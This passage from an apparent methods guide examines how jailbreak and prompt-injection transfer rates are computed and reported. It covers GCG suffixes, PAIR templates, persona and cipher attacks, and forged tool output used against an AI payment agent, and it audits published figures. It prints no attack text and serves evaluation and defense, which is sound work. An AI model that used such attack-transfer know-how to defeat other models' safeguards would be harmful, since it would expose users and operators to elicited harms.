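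Other groupings, such as source model, can also be weighted unevenly. Jain and colleagues replayed 50 attack sequences against GPT-5.4, of which 38 were found on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 on Claude Opus 4.6. Pooling the trials gives a transfer rate of 7.3 percent, while weighting the two source models equally gives 9.6 percent.

### What each total is good for

The per-prompt rate is useful for studying a specific set of prompts, as when a defender finds a collection of leaked jailbreaks and wants to know how many would work on the target. It is a poor measure of how safe the target is, because it depends on how many near-copies the attack produced. If the evaluator added another 40 prompts for behavior A that transferred at the same rate as the first 40, the rate would rise from 66 to 72 percent even though the target had not complied with any new behavior.

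The behavior-average rate is better for comparing attacks or targets, since each kind of harm counts equally. It estimates the chance that a random working prompt for a random behavior transfers. But D and E, with one prompt each, count as much as A with 40, so a single lucky response can move the average by 20 points.

The at-least-one rate measures exposure, because an attacker who wants a harmful answer needs only one and may lose very little when a prompt fails. But the rate doesn't reflect how many prompts failed first, and it is the same for every attack that reaches 100 percent.

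Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a language model to write attacks on a small open model and tested it on 26 behaviors with eight attacks each. These were direct attacks, but the arithmetic is the same for transfer. Before training, 4.3 percent of the attacks worked, and 23.1 percent of the behaviors had at least one success. After 24 training iterations under each of three setups, every behavior had at least one success, while the share of attacks that worked was 53, 67 and 84 percent. The choice of setup would therefore matter to an attacker with one try per behavior, though not to one with eight.

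### Comparing at equal numbers of prompts

Since extra prompts can only raise an at-least-one rate, such rates are comparable only at equal numbers of prompts. In the example, A had 40 chances to transfer and D had one, so the 40 percent mixes very different amounts of effort. To equalize them, the evaluator can fix a number k and calculate the chance that at least one of k prompts, drawn at random from a behavior's m prompts, is among the t that transferred:

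1 − C(m − t, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. *Cortex* uses this estimate, which avoids the error of applying one average success rate to behaviors that differ in difficulty.

With k = 1, the average over the five behaviors is the behavior-average rate, 20 percent. With k = 3, the chances are 99 percent for A, 60 percent for B and zero for C, which average 53 percent. But this average leaves out D and E, which have fewer than three prompts and may be the hardest of the five. To include them, the evaluator would have to find more working prompts for them or stay with k = 1.

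In an adaptive search, each prompt builds on the last, so the prompts aren't independent samples. *Cortex* counts a whole search as one trial with its own budget, and two searches are comparable only if their budgets match.

Allowing one attack more responses than another can reverse their ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared their fictional-story attack with one that rewords the request repeatedly, both on Vicuna 7B. With one response per request for the story and up to 25 for the rewording, rewording led by 64 to 32 percent. When they allowed each attack up to five responses, the story attack led by 66 to 16 percent. The rewording attack also went from five separate starting points to one, which may explain part of the reversal. Rewording also makes extra calls to a model to revise and check its prompts, so the two attacks can require different amounts of computation even when they are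 allowed the same number of responses.

### Three templates against the best one

Many attacks come with several templates or settings, and papers often report only the best result. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose also reporting "union coverage", the share of behaviors on which at least one setting works. They ran PAIR with its three published templates on 100 HarmBench behaviors, directly against two small open models. The last column, which isn't in the paper, gives the union coverage that would result if each template's successes were independent of the others'.

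| Target and rounds of rewriting | Average template | Best template | At least one of three | If independent (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, 1 | 20% | 24% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral 7B, 2 | 40% | 47% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B, 3 | 59% | 69% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 1 | 31% | 35% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 2 | 57% | 61% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 3 | 67% | 75% | 93% | 96% |

On Mistral after one round, the union's rate is double the best template's, a gap of 24 points. Across the table, the gap ranges from 18 to 31 points. A defender who tested only the best template would miss many behaviors that an attacker could elicit with the other two.

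Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that they work on different behaviors. The results don't establish this, because the union counts three tries per behavior and the best template's rate counts only one. The unions are close to what independent tries would give, and repeated runs of a single template might do as well. If three runs of the best template each had a 24 percent chance on every behavior, they would reach 56 percent, more than the 48 percent from three different templates. Real behaviors differ in difficulty, so the true figure would be lower. The fair comparison is still between three runs of the best template and one run of each template. Maple and colleagues can't make that comparison because they ran each template only once, to keep the effect of repeated sampling out of its rate.

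They also tested an attack that encodes the request, under 36 settings. On Mistral 7B, the best setting worked on 81 percent of behaviors and the average setting on 16 percent. For every behavior, at least one setting worked. On Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding figures were 17, 3 and 43 percent. The average depends heavily on which settings the researchers included. On Mistral, 15 of the 36 never worked, and leaving them out would raise the average to 27 percent. The share of behaviors on which at least one setting worked wouldn't change, but it reflects 36 chances for the attack to succeed and 36 chances for the judge to make a mistake.

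Readers also have to check which rate a paper means by "Top-1". Chouldechova and colleagues found that some papers use the term for the rate when each behavior can have its own best prompt, and others for the rate when a single template is used for all behaviors. For Mistral after one round, the first rate is 48 percent and the second is 24 percent.

### How many models each attack defeats

A study that sends every attack to many models can also count how many models each attack defeats. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) did this with 14 models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and 4,371 attacks that people had written in a public contest to trick an AI payment agent. For 2,809 of the attacks, the agent's rules forbade payments to some recipients, and an attack succeeded if money went to one of them. Payment records show whether this happened, so the result doesn't depend on a judge.

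Uchibeke replayed each attack in two ways, sending either the attacker's final message alone or the full series of messages.

| Models defeated, out of 14 | Attacks, final message only | Attacks, full series |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,799 | 2,736 |
| 1 | 10 | 33 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 |

No attack defeated more than five models, and Uchibeke concludes that transfer was limited. That is true in absolute terms, but success was so rare that transfer should also be compared with the success rate of attacks in general. The full-series column contains 130 successes. Treating each in turn as the source success, and the other 13 models as targets, gives 160 transfers out of 1,690 possible, or 9.5 percent. An attack chosen at random works on a given model about a third of 1 percent of the time. An attack that succeeded on one model was therefore more than 25 times as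 likely to succeed on another, though it was still unlikely to do so.

Even that result rests on very few independent attacks. Of the 130 successes, 111 came from 103 attacks in eight contest sessions, all of which forged the output of a tool the agent relied on. Counting both kinds of replay, 24 of the 790 sessions produced all 140 successes, and a single session produced 67. The 9.5 percent therefore mostly measures how well one trick transfers among the seven models it worked on. Uchibeke also ran each combination only once, so some attacks that defeated only one model may have succeeded there or failed elsewhere by chance.

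A looser definition of success would have reversed the conclusion. Under one set of rules, 809 of 1,293 attacks got all 14 models to request a payment, always to a recipient the rules allowed. Counting those requests as successes would make transfer look nearly perfect. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the payment check evaluated in the study, but these counts come from runs without the check, and the data are public.

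### Why similar prompts add little evidence

Prompts for the same behavior tend to succeed or fail together because they share the behavior's difficulty, and often a template or an ancestor in the same search. Fifty of them are therefore not 50 independent tests of a target. Tava found that attacks most similar to an earlier success on the same behavior worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than attacks most similar to an earlier failure. Attacks with the most common four-word opening worked 5 to 16 points more often than the rest. By the end of training, at least 80 percent of the attacks in two of the three setups started with that opening, so a batch of about 1,500 attacks consisted largely of variations on one pattern.

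Survey statisticians express the cost of such clustering as a design effect, the factor by which it multiplies the variance of an average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, takes the formula from Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of prompts per behavior and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two prompts for the same behavior. The design effect is 1 when r is 0, because the prompts are independent. It rises to m when r is 1, because all the prompts for a behavior succeed or fail together and so count as one observation.

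Suppose an evaluator sends ten prompts for each of 50 behaviors, half of the 500 prompts succeed, and r is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 500 prompts give about as much information as 135 independent ones. The standard error is 4.3 points instead of the 2.2 that the usual formula gives, and the 95 percent interval widens from about 46–54 percent to 42–58 percent. Doubling the number of behaviors would raise the effective number of prompts from 135 to 270, while doubling the prompts per behavior would raise it only to 149.

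When behaviors have different numbers of prompts, m in the formula becomes Σm_i² / Σm_i. For behaviors A to E, this is 1,636/50, or about 33. With r at 0.3, the design effect is 10.5, so the 50 prompts used to calculate the 66 percent give about as much information as five independent prompts.

An evaluator has to estimate r from the data because it varies a lot. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) compared ordinary and clustered standard errors on three ability tests. One has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, which is similar to phrasing one behavior in ten ways. The ratio of clustered to ordinary error on that test was 1.88, which implies an r of about 0.28. The ratio was 3.05 on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and only 1.10 on another reading test. None of these tests involves jailbreaks, so they only suggest plausible values of r.

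### Resampling whole behaviors

The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The evaluator draws behaviors at random from the list, with replacement, until there are as many as the list contains. Each draw includes all of the behavior's prompts and their results. The evaluator recalculates the rate, repeats the process a thousand times or more, and takes the range containing the middle 95 percent of the rates as the confidence interval. Tava resamples behaviors in this way, Uchibeke resamples contest sessions, and Jain and colleagues resample whole attack sequences for their transfer intervals. Software such as *evalci* (2026) automates the procedure.

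The bootstrap interval for the per-prompt rate of 66 percent runs from 0 to about 77 percent. About a third of the resamples leave out behavior A, and the rate is never above 20 percent in those or below 60 percent in the rest. Treating the 50 prompts as independent would have given an interval of about 52 to 78 percent, which hides that the result depends on a single behavior.

The behavior-average and at-least-one rates have one value per behavior, so an ordinary standard error across behaviors already accounts for the clustering. Miller similarly recommends averaging repeated answers to one question before calculating the standard error across questions.

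What to resample depends on what the evaluator wants to generalize to. Resampling behaviors gives an interval for other behaviors attacked with the same templates. That interval doesn't account for how transfer might differ with new templates, and three templates are too few to estimate this variation. If the prompts are variants of a few source attacks, the evaluator should resample the source attacks, keeping all the variants of each together.

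Clustered intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few clusters. *GYROval* reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to have a 5 percent false positive rate have a rate of 8 to 12 percent. It cites a common minimum of about 50 clusters. A list of 100 behaviors is above that minimum, but may not be after filtering for source success. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) tests several kinds of interval on simulated clustered data and favors a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate.

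The bootstrap also fails when nothing transfers, because every resample gives zero and the interval has no width. A rule of thumb for this case is that if an event never occurs in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper limit on its true rate is about 3/n. With the payment check switched on, Uchibeke recorded no forbidden payments in 69,297 replays. Treating the replays as independent would give an upper limit of 0.0043 percent. Uchibeke instead counts the 790 sessions that the attacks came from, which gives 0.38 percent, almost 90 times as high. Likewise, an evaluator who sees no transfers among 200 prompts for 20 behaviors should put the limit at 15 percent of behaviors, not 1.5 percent of prompts.

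## Comparing transfer rates between model pairs

Attacks often seem to transfer more easily from one model to another than in the reverse direction. When both transfer rates are computed from the same set of prompts, this asymmetry follows entirely from how often each model complies, though researchers tend to attribute it to the attacks.

### Two directions on one prompt set

In the invented table, the source answered 60 of the 100 attack prompts and the target answered 36; 30 prompts worked on both. The transfer rate from source to target is 30/60, or 50 percent. In the other direction, starting from the 36 prompts that worked on the target, the rate is 30/36, or 83 percent. A prompt that works on both models counts as a transfer in either direction, so the two rates have the same numerator and differ only in their denominators.

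Dividing one rate by the other cancels the numerator:

P(T | S) / P(S | T) = [P(S and T) / P(S)] / [P(S and T) / P(T)] = P(T) / P(S).

The ratio of the two transfer rates therefore equals the ratio of the two models' overall success rates, here 36/60 or 0.6. It would still be 0.6 if success on one model were independent of success on the other, because the transfer rates would then equal the overall success rates of 36 and 60 percent.

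A model is strict if it answers few attack prompts and lax if it answers many. On a shared prompt set, attacks always transfer at a higher rate from the strict model to the lax one than in the other direction, unless no prompt works on both. The rate from lax to strict cannot exceed 36/60, or 60 percent, here, so the 50 percent in the table is only 10 points below the maximum.

### Prompts made separately on each model

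The formula does not apply when each source has its own prompts, because the two directions then count different successes. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) tested this case in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*. They used an automated search to make 100 suffixes for each of 100 requests on Llama 3.2 1B, did the same on Qwen2.5 3B, and tried a sample of each model's suffixes on the other model. Suffixes from Llama, the stricter model, worked more often on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama, where success was very rare.

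This asymmetry is an empirical result, but it could arise because Llama's suffixes are stronger or because Qwen is an easier target for any suffix. As a rough check, the constants in the paper's regressions imply the following success rates for a request and suffix with average features.

| Suffixes made on | Tried on Qwen (derived) | Tried on Llama (derived) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 7.9% | 0.04% |
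| Llama | 0.5% | 1.1% |

Llama's suffixes work about 14 times as often on Qwen as Qwen's do on Llama. But Qwen's suffixes also work about 7 times as often on Qwen itself as Llama's do on Llama. Dividing by that leaves a factor of about 2, which could easily be noise because so few of Qwen's suffixes worked on Llama. Most of the asymmetry therefore seems to come from Qwen being easier to attack. These figures are model predictions, not measured rates, so they indicate only the rough size of each effect.

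Transfer also depends on the request. Ball and colleagues measured how strongly each request activates a model's "refusal direction", the difference between its average internal activity on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. When they tried Llama's suffixes on Qwen, a request that activated this direction one standard deviation more strongly had about a quarter of the odds of success. This effect was slightly larger than that of either suffix property they measured. Rewording requests to move them along the direction changed success rates as predicted, but only weakly, with correlations of −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama.

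A better test of whether strict models yield stronger attacks holds the target fixed. The evaluator takes attacks made for the same behaviors on a strict source and a lax source, and sends both sets to a third model. That model's laxness then affects both transfer rates equally.

### Two competition matrices

Two public contests in which people tried to make AI agents break their rules supply enough data to attempt a comparison of transfer rates between model pairs. Each study reports a matrix with a row for every source model and a column for every target model. Each cell gives the share of the source model's selected attacks that worked on the target model.

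| | *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (July 2025) | *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models attacked in the contest | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Attacks selected per model and scenario | up to 5 | up to 9 |
| Attacks selected in all | 4,700 | 2,679 |

Both studies selected only attacks that had succeeded on the source model, and the earlier one first filtered them with a stricter judge. Each cell is therefore a success rate among attacks that worked on that row's source model, so each row has its own set of prompts.

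*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that attacks on more robust models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, also tend to work on less robust ones. It suggests using transferability as a proxy for an attack's strength. If all 22 models contributed, the selection could have held at most 4,840 attacks, so nearly every combination of model and scenario supplied its full five attacks. The rows therefore cover almost the same scenarios in almost equal numbers, which makes them fairly comparable.

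The study also finds similar weaknesses within model families, such as Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. A high transfer rate between two models doesn't establish this on its own, because the attacks in that row may be strong or the target in that column may be easy to jailbreak. Suppose the row averages 40 percent, the column averages 50 percent and the whole matrix averages 30 percent. The expected rate for that pair is then 60 percent (40 + 50 − 30), and only a higher rate would suggest a weakness specific to the pair.

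The 2026 matrix has much larger gaps between sources.

| Attacks found on | Number | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 50% or more (rerun) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | 12% or more | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on laxer models |

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* suggests that attacks that beat strong safety training exploit more fundamental weaknesses, while attacks on lax models often use simpler strategies that don't work on strict ones. Comparing the 44–81 percent transfer rates from Opus with the 0 percent rate from Qwen to Opus overstates the evidence for this explanation. The organizers ran all 2,679 attacks on both models, and 53 percent worked on Qwen but only 2.5 percent worked on Opus. The transfer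 rate from Qwen to Opus in this set could therefore not have exceeded 2.5/53, or about 5 percent, even if every attack that beat Opus had also beaten Qwen.

The column for Opus is better evidence because the target is the same throughout. Sonnet's attacks succeed against Opus at least 12 percent of the time, compared with 1–5 percent for attacks from GPT and Grok and zero for Qwen's. The study finds the same trend in nearly every column. Sonnet and Opus are from the same family, which may explain part of the drop from Sonnet to GPT and Grok, but it can't explain the further drop to Qwen.

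But the rows don't cover the same scenarios. In the two main rounds of the contest, attackers beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. If those 13 are easy on every model, the attacks that beat Opus will transfer well for that reason alone. Limiting every row to the 13 scenarios would test this, although some rows would become very small.

Both studies also give reasons for caution. According to the 2025 study, o3's late entry into the contest may have inflated its attack success rate. By then participants presumably had attacks that had worked on other models, so the high transfer from o3 may partly reflect reuse of those attacks. In the 2026 contest, participants chose which models and scenarios to attack, and the 50 most active accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Most models still faced between 130 and 160 attackers, and models with more attackers did not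 have clearly higher attack success rates.

The 2026 study also warns that participants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may inflate transfer. If someone finds an attack on Qwen and refines it until it works on Opus, the matrix records it as an Opus attack and counts its success on Qwen as transfer from Opus. The organizers removed duplicates only within the same model and scenario, so identical text can appear in two rows. This reuse probably inflates transfer from strict models to lax ones more than the reverse, because people attacking a hard model are likely to start with what already works on easy ones. The organizers could check this if they recorded which model each attack was first developed on.

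### An older target and a newer one

Evaluators also compare older and newer versions of a target to find out whether the new one is safer. Suppose the older version answers 30 percent of plain requests and 46 percent of attack prompts. The newer one, tested with the same prompts and judge, answers 10 percent of plain requests and 26 percent of attack prompts.

| | Older target | Newer target |
|---|---|---|
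| Plain-request rate | 30% | 10% |
| Raw transfer rate | 46% | 26% |
| Net gain | 16 points | 16 points |
| Rescaled gain | 16/70 = 22.9% | 16/90 = 17.8% |
| Attack rate divided by plain rate | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The raw rate falls by 20 points, so someone using this attack will get fewer harmful answers from the newer target. A company replacing one model with another usually needs to know this.

The unchanged net gain means that the attack adds as many harmful answers as before, but the newer model still resists it better. The newer model refuses 20 more plain requests out of every 100, and on balance those additional refusals hold up under attack. If the attack could easily undo them, the raw rate would have stayed at 46 percent and the net gain would have risen to 36 points.

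The rescaled gain is 5 points lower for the newer model, but this drop is too small to support any claim. With 100 behaviors per target, its standard error is about 10 points if the four runs are treated as independent samples. A real drop would be a modest improvement, because the attack would achieve a smaller share of the possible increase over the baseline. The ratio rises, which makes the newer model look worse, mainly because its baseline is lower.

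*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 2,679 selected attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro was at a disadvantage because 344 of the attacks had already succeeded against it. Even if all 344 worked again, its rate on the others would be about 37 percent, still more than twice Gemini 3 Pro's rate. No control run is available, but an agent would presumably seldom take these harmful actions without an attack, so the baselines are probably close to zero.

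The newer model is clearly more resistant to this collection of attacks, but it may not resist new ones as well, because nobody in the contest had adapted an attack to it. Developers train against known attacks, so scores on an old collection can improve faster than general resistance. To test general resistance, the evaluator would have to give attackers the same time and budget on both versions.

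### Larger and smaller models

Attack success rates and increases over baseline can lead to different conclusions about how model size affects safety. Suppose the small model in a family answers 30 percent of plain requests and 46 percent of attack prompts, and the large one answers 10 and 26 percent. The large model is safer under attack, but the attack raises both models' rates by 16 percentage points. On a shared prompt set, attacks will also transfer better from large to small than from small to large simply because the large model is stricter, so the difference doesn't show that large models produce better attacks.

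A small model may also fail to understand an attack prompt. Suppose it answers 30 percent of plain requests but only 26 percent of attack prompts, because the rewording confuses it. Its net gain is −4 points. The large model also answers 26 percent of attack prompts, but only 10 percent of plain requests, so its net gain is 16 points. Net gain then makes the large model look more vulnerable, although the difference arises because it understands the prompt better and refuses more plain requests.

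The contests give mixed evidence on whether size or ability improves robustness. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes GPT-4.5 as about ten times larger than GPT-4o and much more capable, but not proportionally more robust. In the 2026 contest, attacks succeeded on 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5, the order one would expect if ability helped. Across all 13 models, however, the correlation between a science test score and the attack success rate was only −0.31 (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85 percent on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. These rates are for direct attacks, in which participants could adjust their prompts to each model, so they are less affected than fixed-prompt rates by small models failing to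 understand the prompt.

### Measures that treat both models alike

An evaluator who wants to know how much two models' weaknesses overlap, regardless of the direction of transfer, can use a measure that doesn't change when the models swap roles.

The overlap is the number of prompts that work on both models divided by the number that work on at least one. In the invented table that is 30/(60 + 36 − 30) = 30/66, or 45 percent. The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation between two yes/no outcomes. With 30 prompts working on both models, 34 on neither, 30 on the source only and 6 on the target only, it is

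(30 × 34 − 30 × 6) / √(60 × 40 × 36 × 64) = 0.36.

The third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), describes how well success on one model separates prompts that work on the other from prompts that fail there. From source to target, it is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that worked on the target did better on the source than a randomly chosen prompt that failed on the target, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that source results separate the two groups no better than chance, and 1 means that they separate them perfectly. In the table, AUROC is 0.68 from source to target and 0.675 in the other direction, so an evaluator can average the two with little loss of information.

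| Measure | Invented table | If the models were independent | Highest possible with these success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source to target | 50% | 36% | 60% |
| Target to source | 83% | 60% | 100% |
| Overlap | 45% | 29% | 60% |
| Phi | 0.36 | 0 | 0.61 |
| AUROC, average of both directions | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.81 |

Overlap is easy to explain, but it rises as models answer more prompts. Two unrelated models that each answer 90 percent of prompts have an overlap of 82 percent. Phi and AUROC have fixed values for unrelated models, which makes them better for comparing pairs. Neither can reach 1 here, because the two models have different success rates and the source score is only yes or no.

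Angell and colleagues used AUROC to compare 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 requests, for a total of 10,329 attack prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge scored each response from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength on the source model was its average score across the ten responses, and it counted as a success on the target model if its highest score was at least 0.5. Ten graded responses allow a finer ranking of prompts than a single yes-or-no result.

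The study compared each model pair's AUROC with how similarly the two models represent 10,000 harmless prompts internally. For each prompt, it found the 100 other prompts that each model represents most similarly to it, then measured how much the two lists agree. No pair with high similarity had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high AUROC. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

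The study counts 380 pairs, which is every ordered pair of 20 models. It averages the two directions of each pair, which leaves 190 distinct values, and each model appears in 19 of them. The result for large models is based on 15 distinct pairs among six models, three of which are versions of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The pattern is therefore less certain than it would be with 380 independent values.

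Angell and colleagues also tried to raise transfer by training a source model to imitate the target's answers to harmless requests. Transfer rose in all three pairs they tested. In this experiment they used a source-conditioned measure, which averages the target scores of prompts whose strength on the source passed a threshold. But training the source also changes which prompts pass. If the source became stricter, only stronger attacks or easier requests would remain, and the measure could rise even if the two models had grown no more alike. Reporting the AUROC before and after training would help distinguish this selection effect from greater similarity between the models.

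The version published in 2026, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, adds that transfer is far more common for attacks that give the model a persona than for attacks written in a cipher. It attributes the difference to natural language drawing on representations that the models share. Some targets may also be unable to read the cipher, which would lower transfer regardless of how strong their safeguards are.

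None of the three measures removes the effect of easy requests. Suppose two models both answer 80 percent of the attack prompts for one half of the requests and 20 percent for the other half. Within each half, success on one model is unrelated to success on the other. Each model answers 50 percent of prompts overall, and both answer the same prompt 34 percent of the time, since (0.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 0.34. Phi is 0.36 and the AUROC is 0.68, the same as in the invented table, and the overlap is 52 percent, even though the models share no weakness beyond answering the same requests more often.

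Restricting the invented table to the 80 behaviors whose plain request the target refused lowers phi from 0.36 to 0.29, but as before, this corrects for only part of the effect. An evaluator with several attack prompts per request can do better by comparing each prompt only with others for the same request. In Angell and colleagues' design, this would mean calculating an AUROC over the 33 strategies for each request and averaging the results. AUROC is undefined for requests on which every strategy succeeds or every strategy fails, so those requests would drop out, and the evaluator should report how many remain.

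## Checking and reporting a transfer figure

A published transfer rate is usually a single percentage with a sentence or two about how the researchers got it. To interpret it, a reader needs to know the unit, the denominator, how the prompts were selected, the plain-request rate, and how many prompts each success took. Papers often scatter these details across the methods, captions and appendices. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of success rates are frequently ambiguous, and that researchers often leave the calculation out of the code they release.

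### What to look for

The unit is whatever the researchers counted, such as responses, prompts or behaviors. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, list three formulas called ASR, one that counts attempts and two that count behaviors. *JailBound* also has a "risk coverage rate", the share of harm categories in which at least one attack worked. With ten categories, ten successes in 1,000 attempts could give 100 percent coverage. If a paper doesn't state its unit, readers can mistake a few successes for a high success rate.

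The name of a rate doesn't reliably indicate its denominator. On the invented table, the "transfer success rate" of *JailBound* would be 36 percent, the "transfer attack success rate" of Feng and colleagues 50 percent, and the "transferability rate" formula in *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* 30 percent. The "transfer ratio" in *SoK* (2026), which divides the target's success rate by the source's, would be 60 percent. When a paper omits the denominator, a reader can test a guess by multiplying it by the reported percentage. If the result is far from a whole number, the guess is wrong.

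The selection rule determines which prompts and requests are counted. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) took suffixes made on Qwen3-4B and tested them on other models, using 20 pairs of tasks on which the attack had had some success on Qwen3-4B. Suffixes made for a single task worked 24.7 percent of the time on the larger Qwen3-32B and less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A pair could qualify without the attack working every time, and the success rate on Qwen3-4B itself was only 61.3 percent. If that rate covers the same 20 pairs, the success rate on Qwen3-32B was about 40 percent of the rate on Qwen3-4B. A reader who assumed that every attack had worked on Qwen3-4B would calculate about 25 percent instead.

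Selection also affects the plain-request rate. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, researchers sent about 12,000 requests to 12 models and kept those that got an unsafe answer from at least two. From these they favored requests that most models had handled safely, and two reviewers picked the final 264. Each of the 264 therefore had an unsafe rate of at least about 17 percent in the screening, but the plain-request rate on the eight models in the benchmark was 11.08 percent. Regression to the mean may explain the drop, or the eight models may be stricter. Either way, the 11.08 percent doesn't show how models treat harmful requests in general, because researchers chose these requests for getting safe answers from some models and unsafe answers from others.

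The same researchers tuned their attacks on three models and later found that one of them, a version of Qwen2.5 7B, was also among the eight targets. They kept it but disclosed the overlap and warned that its result may be too high, so readers can discount the figure.

If a report omits the plain-request rate, it credits the attack with answers that the target would have given anyway. Luo and Han allowed the plain request as many queries per behavior as the attack. With 15 queries each, GCG suffixes worked for 99 percent of behaviors on GPT-3.5 and the plain request for 56 percent. The rates were 15 and 7 percent on GPT-4o, and 2 and 5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4, where the attack did no better than the plain request. The plain-request rate also depends on the number of queries. On GPT-3.5, it rose from 46 percent with 5 queries to 67 percent with 80.

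Averages over several targets should also be broken down by target. Across the eight MLCommons targets, attacks raised the unsafe rate from 11.08 to 18.65 percent, an increase of 7.57 points. The three smallest models had an average increase of about 21 points. If each model has equal weight, the average change for the other five must be about zero. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than without it.

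The number of prompts behind each success is especially easy to lose, because other papers tend to repeat the percentage without its row label.

### An audit of a repeated figure

*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (May 2026) mentions as background that GCG prompts made on Vicuna and Guanaco transferred at over 45 percent to Claude-1 and GPT-4, and at over 85 percent to GPT-3.5. It cites *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced GCG. That paper's transfer table gives the percentage of 388 behaviors on which each approach worked.

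| What the target received | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude-1 | Claude-2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain request, with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| One suffix made on Vicuna (better of two) | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| One suffix made on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| Three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
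| Any of up to four prompts | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

The repeated figure comes from the last row, the only one with rates above 45 percent for GPT-4 and Claude-1 and above 85 percent for GPT-3.5. For each behavior, Zou and colleagues tried the three short suffixes and the joined one, stopping as soon as one worked. The row therefore gives the share of behaviors for which at least one of up to four prompts worked. The draft-model paper refers to the prompts' "transfer success rates", which sounds like the share of prompts that transfer. No single prompt in the table worked for more than 34.5 percent of behaviors on GPT-4 or 38.4 percent on Claude-1.

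The best single prompt also depends on the target. Joining the suffixes gives the highest single-prompt rate on GPT-3.5 and the lowest on GPT-4, where the long suffix often led the model to ask what the user meant. An attacker with one try per behavior would have to choose a suffix without knowing which works best on the target.

The three suffixes in the GPT-4 column tend to work on the same behaviors, presumably the easier ones. If they worked independently, at least one of them would work on about 65 percent of behaviors. The actual figure is 46.9 percent, even with a fourth prompt.

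The denominator is all 388 behaviors, whether or not a suffix worked on the source models. The percentages here are consistent with the caption, since all 23 nonzero values in the table match a whole number of behaviors out of 388. For instance, 86.6 percent is 336 behaviors. Only about 39 percent of possible values with one decimal place would match a whole number. These are raw rates, although the draft-model paper defines a transferable prompt as one that works on both models.

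That mismatch probably matters little. In a separate experiment, Zou and colleagues found that a suffix made on Vicuna 7B worked on that model for 98 of 100 new behaviors. When nearly everything works on the source model, the raw and source-conditioned rates are almost the same. The number of prompts matters much more. The GPT-4 figure is 29.1 percent for the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix, but rises to 46.9 percent when a behavior counts as a success if any of four prompts works.

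The selection rule is mostly sound. The researchers kept the suffix from each search that had the lowest loss on the source models, and they searched on 25 behaviors and tested on 388 others. The exception is the row for Vicuna alone, which reports whichever of two suffixes worked better on the target model, so it slightly overestimates the success rate of one suffix chosen in advance.

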